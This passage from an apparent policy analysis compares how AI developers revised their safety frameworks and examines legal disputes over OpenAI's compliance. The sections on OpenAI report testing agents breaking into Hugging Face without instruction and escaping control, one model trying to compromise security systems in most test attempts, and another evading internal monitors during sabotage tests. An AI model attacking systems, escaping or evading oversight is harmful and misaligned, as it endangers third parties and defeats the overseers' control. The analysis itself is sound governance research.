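Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In the final version, from August, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version omitted. Between the two, in July, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence in a footnote. It suggests that xAI removed limits its own model had already passed, but xAI might also have decided that the draft thresholds were badly chosen.

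Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the safety case for a model | Will revise it through further testing and new threat models | May revise it if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
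| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Risk relative to competitors | No provision | Can help justify a release |

The frameworks would look better if judged by the range of risks they cover. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of models. Linden and colleagues found that privacy policies changed in a similar way after the GDPR, covering more practices in more general terms. In both cases, scope grew but precision fell, so a researcher who measured only one of them would miss the change in the other.

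Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some looser wording may reflect lessons from using the earlier version. They object that the companies did not explain the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change reflects such lessons or a weaker commitment.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic has explained its revisions in more detail than most companies. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar framework. Anthropic committed that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a corresponding set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place before continuing.

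After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had missed some requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better system for tracking compliance. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced prespecified tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold.

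There are good reasons for both changes. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving them, and a fixed test can miss a new danger. But the three-day lapse was visible only because the original policy had set an exact deadline.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its policy's promise to protect certain models against theft. The promise had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under a foreign state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards on a model's answers, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied this security standard to its models, when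 a company would have most reason to drop a promise it expected not to keep.

### Version 2.2 against version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026), issued on February 24, has no such commitment. It instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

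| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training and deployment | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors |
| Next AI research threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Main duty at that threshold | Show how it has reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level | Carry out listed security and monitoring projects and publish the findings |
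| Protection against theft by foreign states | Expected at a higher safety level | Recommended for the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They point out that the promise to pause always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

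Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework makes the weaker position the default. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, but only if it has a clear lead over everyone else or if all competitors with such models can already make that argument. The promise does not apply if even one serious competitor is close behind and careless about safety.

Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises are modest. It says it "will" maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These protections include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. For more demanding safeguards, the policy describes what a developer "should" do. The policy is narrower than before but no vaguer, because readers can now distinguish what Anthropic commits to from what it hopes to do.

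#### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic replaced its old AI research threshold soon after its models had come close to it. On February 10, two weeks before the replacement, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

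The timing fits the prediction that developers will avoid thresholds with definite consequences. But Anthropic did part of the work anyway. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all its models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) revised the new threshold, specifying two ways to meet it. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend "could" lead to still faster acceleration.

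Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) raised the second standard. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research, and further acceleration must seem "likely". If progress without AI's help would be one unit a year and the previous record was two, then two units a year would have met April's test of speed, but July's test requires four.

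Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The company doesn't expect that acceleration if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This reason is coherent, and the later wording is more precise than the original. The later wording also allows AI to do much more of Anthropic's research before the strictest safeguards are required.

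The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 raised the level of help required, so that a model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but lowered the damage required to roughly that of COVID-19 or worse. Footnotes now give examples of the team's budget and training, which would help an outsider judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

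### Reports and goals in place of a promise

The Risk Reports are Anthropic's main replacement for its promise to pause. Each must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, what safeguards it has, and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The reports cover released models and internal ones that pose significant additional risks. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

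Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, such as that the expected harm from known problems is low, and gives evidence for them. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute the report's conclusion, but Anthropic cannot violate it, because it is a judgment rather than a promise.

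Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are significant. Later versions strengthened one check on these decisions and weakened another. In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

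Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. The early record suggests that such goals can still affect conduct. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had planned to develop an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that was at least as effective as the attempts of outsiders it pays. It reported meeting this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own results, so this is weaker evidence than an audit would provide.

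### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk in every category was medium or lower after safeguards. It would continue developing the model only if no category was above high.

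The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying other policies would address it. It also reclassified long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out extended tasks without human direction, as a research category. Research categories call mainly for further study, without the thresholds that trigger safeguards in tracked categories. The status of long-range autonomy later became important in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

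OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, as Stelling and colleagues summarize them, require it to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion might fail these criteria because its effects are hard to measure, but OpenAI did not explain how each excluded risk fell short. It also dropped work from the beta version that was meant to find new categories of danger. The framework therefore became narrower, although its thresholds were still more precise than those of most competitors.

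The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and checks that it does not meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm.

Other companies have similar provisions. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model may fall below it if an equally dangerous one is already available. As with the RISE Act's reference to "industry peers", one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

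### The separate legal documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Each company has one document for regulators and another for its own safety policy.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will meet any additional or different legal requirements through other documents. Anthropic would therefore probably not be fined for noncompliance if it broke a promise in the voluntary policy.

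Anthropic's voluntary policy is not entirely separate from its legal obligations. Anthropic says the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to a false claim in a Risk Report.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and SB 53 also define catastrophic risk differently. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic says it uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles statutory definitions separately. SB 53 has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law also covers help with radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the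 voluntary policy.

A weapon that killed 60 people could thus fall within the law's definition without threatening civilization. The law requires broader coverage than the voluntary policy on this point, though it does not set a required level of safety.

SaferAI had to choose between Anthropic's two documents and scored version 2.2 of the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Its score for Anthropic therefore does not cover the document that carries the legal penalty. This partly matches the prediction about separate legal and voluntary documents, even without a safe harbor.

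The footnote is the clearest example of legal drafting in version 3.0. Anthropic included it to prevent readers from applying a statutory meaning to a voluntary document. This is strategic drafting in a modest sense, but it does not show that the company wrote weaker safeguards to avoid liability.

### Competition, cost and the law

The dates are the best evidence against treating the law as the main cause of these revisions:

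| Date | Revision | Legal duty to have a framework |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops tests specified in advance | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion and adds a provision on competitors | None |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | None |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces firm commitments with "may" | EU duties had just begun |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind removes numbers and named councils | EU duties had just begun |
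| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause | SB 53 and EU duties |

Developers could have anticipated laws that were still under discussion, and ordinary lawsuits were possible throughout. But if developers weakened their promises when no statute rewarded or punished them for what they wrote, similar changes after a safe harbor took effect would not be enough to show that the safe harbor caused them.

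Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy after California's SB 53 took effect. Rewriting the policy did little to reduce the company's exposure to fines, because it already had a separate document for California.

Anthropic (2026) gives several other reasons. The thresholds proved more ambiguous than expected. By early 2026, Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

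Anthropic also says that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. A pause would also cost Anthropic sales, which gives it a financial reason to make this argument but doesn't make the argument wrong.

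According to Williams and Freund, another justification was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require expensive safeguards or a pause. More burdensome commitments create a stronger temptation to interpret the evidence favorably. A safe harbor would add to this temptation if a developer could lose immunity by admitting that a model had crossed a threshold and then releasing it without the promised safeguards.

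A document can also become less detailed for reasons unrelated to competition or law. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. If a safe harbor had taken effect that month, a researcher counting rules might have wrongly attributed the change to the safe harbor.

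### Whether modest promises are better

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favorably. They consider three options Anthropic would have had if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could have paused and, by its own account, lost influence as others moved ahead. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even if that was untrue. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

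They also see drawbacks to replacing a promise to pause with a weaker promise and risk reports. A written promise to pause discourages a company from releasing an unsafe model, because breaking it would attract public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention. An actual pause would also give governments a credible warning, while a report that admits high risk but justifies the release anyway would have less effect. Other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of "moving goalpost" standards.

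Anthropic's experience is also evidence that a demanding promise can work. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop better software for blocking dangerous biological questions, because it needed those safeguards to comply. This is Anthropic's own account, but engineers plausibly get more resources for something their employer has publicly promised. An openly modest policy could lose that benefit even if it is more honest.

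The argument for honesty is also harder to apply to a safe harbor. If a law protected developers for following their own frameworks, it would protect both a company that honestly reduced its promises to what it could achieve and one that reduced them to avoid lawsuits. In either case, version 3.0 would be easier to comply with than version 2.2. To treat the two companies differently, a court would need evidence of motive or a rule on what frameworks must contain at minimum.

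Anthropic's later actions show that a company's conduct can be only loosely tied to its written promises. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In Version 3.4, the company had already said that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the conditions about competitors did not apply.

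In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was evidently willing, but its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current. Under that version, the company can end the pause when it chooses unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

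## Disputes over whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The wording of a safety framework matters most when someone tries to hold the developer to it. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework over a coding model. In July, a break-in by OpenAI's own agents raised doubts about how the company had applied the framework to more dangerous models, and in November California sued. These disputes show which words people argue about, but they can't show how often developers depart from their frameworks, because they involve only one company and a handful of incidents.

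### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had released at that level. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three screening tests.

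OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the consequences of a High rating in a table. The dispute concerns two columns of one row:

| Column | Wording for High cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
| Safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

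The Midas Project, the watchdog group, relied on the safeguards column. It argued that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI read the two columns together. In a system card note, it said it had recently realized that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

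The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. The safeguards column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the row depends on long-range autonomy. But the drafters put other conditions in the safeguards column, including "large-scale" in the same line, so a reader would expect the autonomy condition to be there too.

A second table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. Taken literally, this requirement covers GPT-5.3-Codex. But the entry describes how OpenAI will respond to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that the requirement applies only to models with that capability.

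The Midas Project's reading is more natural, although OpenAI's reading is plausibly what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

#### What OpenAI had done

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed more about what the framework's wording meant than about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of internal models for five months, but it reviewed activity after the fact instead of blocking it in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, so it probably broke its framework if the Midas Project's reading is right.

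Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed reason to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test or threshold for that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. According to the system card, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multistage attacks. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

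OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had used the first approach for both, it would have found it hard to avoid applying the misalignment safeguards. The disputed row doesn't specify which approach to use, so an outsider would still have to resolve this question after settling the meaning of "in conjunction with".

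There is no evidence that OpenAI made the wording ambiguous on purpose. It published the text in April 2025, before California passed SB 53, and said at the time that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. The drafters may not have considered a model that was High in cybersecurity but not autonomous for long periods, though ambiguity can help a developer even when it is unplanned.

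#### The regulator's response

By February, SB 53 had made breaking a published framework a violation of state law. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator or court is known to have decided which reading is correct. Even if OpenAI sincerely believed it had complied, that might not settle a case, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not missing safeguards.

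Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose and change its own plan, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release, which would have taken much less work than building new safeguards.

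### A second framework with fewer consequences

On May 28, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document defines its second and third tiers of cyber capability in nearly the same words the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical, the level above High. But its sections on risk tiers and safeguards omit the framework's disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards and its requirement to halt development of a Critical model. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

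The governance framework is broader in other respects. It covers manipulation, and its threshold for catastrophic harm, taken from SB 53, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", when they might circumvent oversight.

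The February dispute may not be why OpenAI wrote the new document, which also serves as its public summary for Europe's code of practice. Either way, a breach of the Preparedness Framework after May would not automatically be a breach of the framework that California enforces.

### The Critical threshold

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

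In July, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, which suggested that OpenAI might already have had a Critical model without classifying it as one. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and an autonomous attack on a real company resembles the second definition of Critical. But that definition also requires a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, and it gives no test for either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classified GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's other earlier models as High.

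The break-in also bears on the February dispute. The Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The agents in July seem to have done that. If so, the misalignment safeguards could apply to models like these even on OpenAI's reading of the framework. OpenAI could still reply that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment". The July models were also experimental, so their behavior doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

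#### Whether OpenAI halted development

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

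On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations, but its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

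A strict reader could object that OpenAI only slowed development of Astra when its framework required a halt. In February, the company treated a model as High because it could not rule that level out. If the same approach applied in August, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it continued some smaller-scale work.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until it had gathered more evidence, and by then it had strengthened its controls. The order to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and no outsider has to agree that they work. The word "halt" is clear, but OpenAI decides when the duty begins and what is enough to end it.

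The framework may still have changed what OpenAI did. The company delayed a valuable model and accepted monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In OpenAI's own tests, which were based on the July break-in and run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. The break-in would probably have forced many of the changes even without a written threshold, but OpenAI cited both the break-in and the threshold as reasons for slowing down.

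OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Outsiders can criticize that judgment, but without a stated limit on acceptable risk, they would struggle to prove that it broke the framework.

### The unfinished rewrite

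OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security during both training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

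OpenAI promised in February to add the autonomy condition, which would narrow the duty to apply misalignment safeguards. It also promised to extend the framework further into training, which would widen that duty. The revision could therefore make the framework longer and more comprehensive while removing the requirement that critics accused OpenAI of breaking.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. In November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. No revised Preparedness Framework is known to have appeared by early December, so there is no new wording to compare with the April 2025 version.

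OpenAI also sought stricter laws. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding a monitoring duty. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. A company trying only to minimize its legal duties would not do this. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it had already accepted the cost of wider monitoring and a legal duty would impose a similar cost on its rivals.

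### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. Unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state seek an end to conduct that endangers the community.

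Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening allegations cite SB 53. The state could still rely on it indirectly, because unfair competition law lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that violates another statute. The state would then have to address the difference between OpenAI's two frameworks, since the one OpenAI wrote for SB 53 covers internal models only in some cases.

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately omitting or removing safeguards. The state says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation. California has yet to prove these allegations.

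OpenAI's public accounts, which predate the suit, address some of these points. In September it said that, based on later testing, the safeguards on the products it had released at the time would have prevented the incident. In October it said it had reduced the experimental models' safeguards to test the full extent of their cyber risks. These accounts support an argument that OpenAI had a legitimate reason for the tests, but they confirm that the experimental models had less protection than the public ones. California can also compare the monitoring gaps OpenAI admitted with the company's earlier assurances.

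The two legal theories give developers different reasons to change their documents. A company that had promised less oversight would be harder to sue for misleading the public. Vague promises offer much less protection against a public nuisance claim, which can succeed because of the danger itself. The allegation about internal policies raises another problem, because if a company's private safety rules help the state prove its case, lawyers may advise other companies to write fewer of them. This is a version of Ramakrishnan's concern about recording dangers.

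### A hypothetical case under SB 3444

Suppose Illinois had enacted SB 3444 before July and OpenAI had used the Preparedness Framework as its published protocol. Suppose also that the break-in had spread to other companies and caused $2 billion in property damage. The example needs this invented damage because the bill covers only disasters.

The parties would probably contest at least three requirements:

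| Requirement for immunity | OpenAI's likely argument | The injured companies' likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted without meaningful human intervention | Nobody told the agents to attack these companies | Staff set the agents hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards |
| OpenAI followed its protocol before release | It had rated the models High, so the duty to halt never applied | The models were Critical, or were autonomous enough to need misalignment safeguards |
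| OpenAI did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | It underestimated the models | It knew they were dangerous and missed warning signs |

On the first requirement, each side would argue the opposite of its usual position. OpenAI would want to show that its agents had acted on their own, because otherwise the immunity would not cover the harm and the companies could bring ordinary negligence claims.

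The second would depend largely on how the court handled unclear wording. If the court interpreted the ambiguity against OpenAI as the drafter, OpenAI could lose its protection over the same phrase it disputed with the Midas Project. If the court accepted OpenAI's account of what it had meant, the companies would have to prove what the models could do, using tests that OpenAI designed and ran.

Adherence after release would not matter here, because the agents were running on experimental models. A court might first have to decide how a condition about conduct "prior to the release" applies to a model the developer never releases.

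The release date would matter more for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model on a large scale before February 5, the company could lose its immunity over any missing misalignment safeguards. The adherence condition would not cover the same omission if large-scale internal use began only afterwards.

A lawyer preparing the framework for SB 3444 would have good reason to replace "halt further development" with "may pause development", because the new wording would qualify just as well and be much harder to breach.

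OpenAI might not need to make that change. The bill offers a route to immunity for developers that comply with another state's framework, and OpenAI could point to its Frontier Governance Framework, whose cyber tiers don't trigger the disputed safeguards or a halt. If a court accepted that route, OpenAI could keep its immunity even if it had broken the Preparedness Framework.
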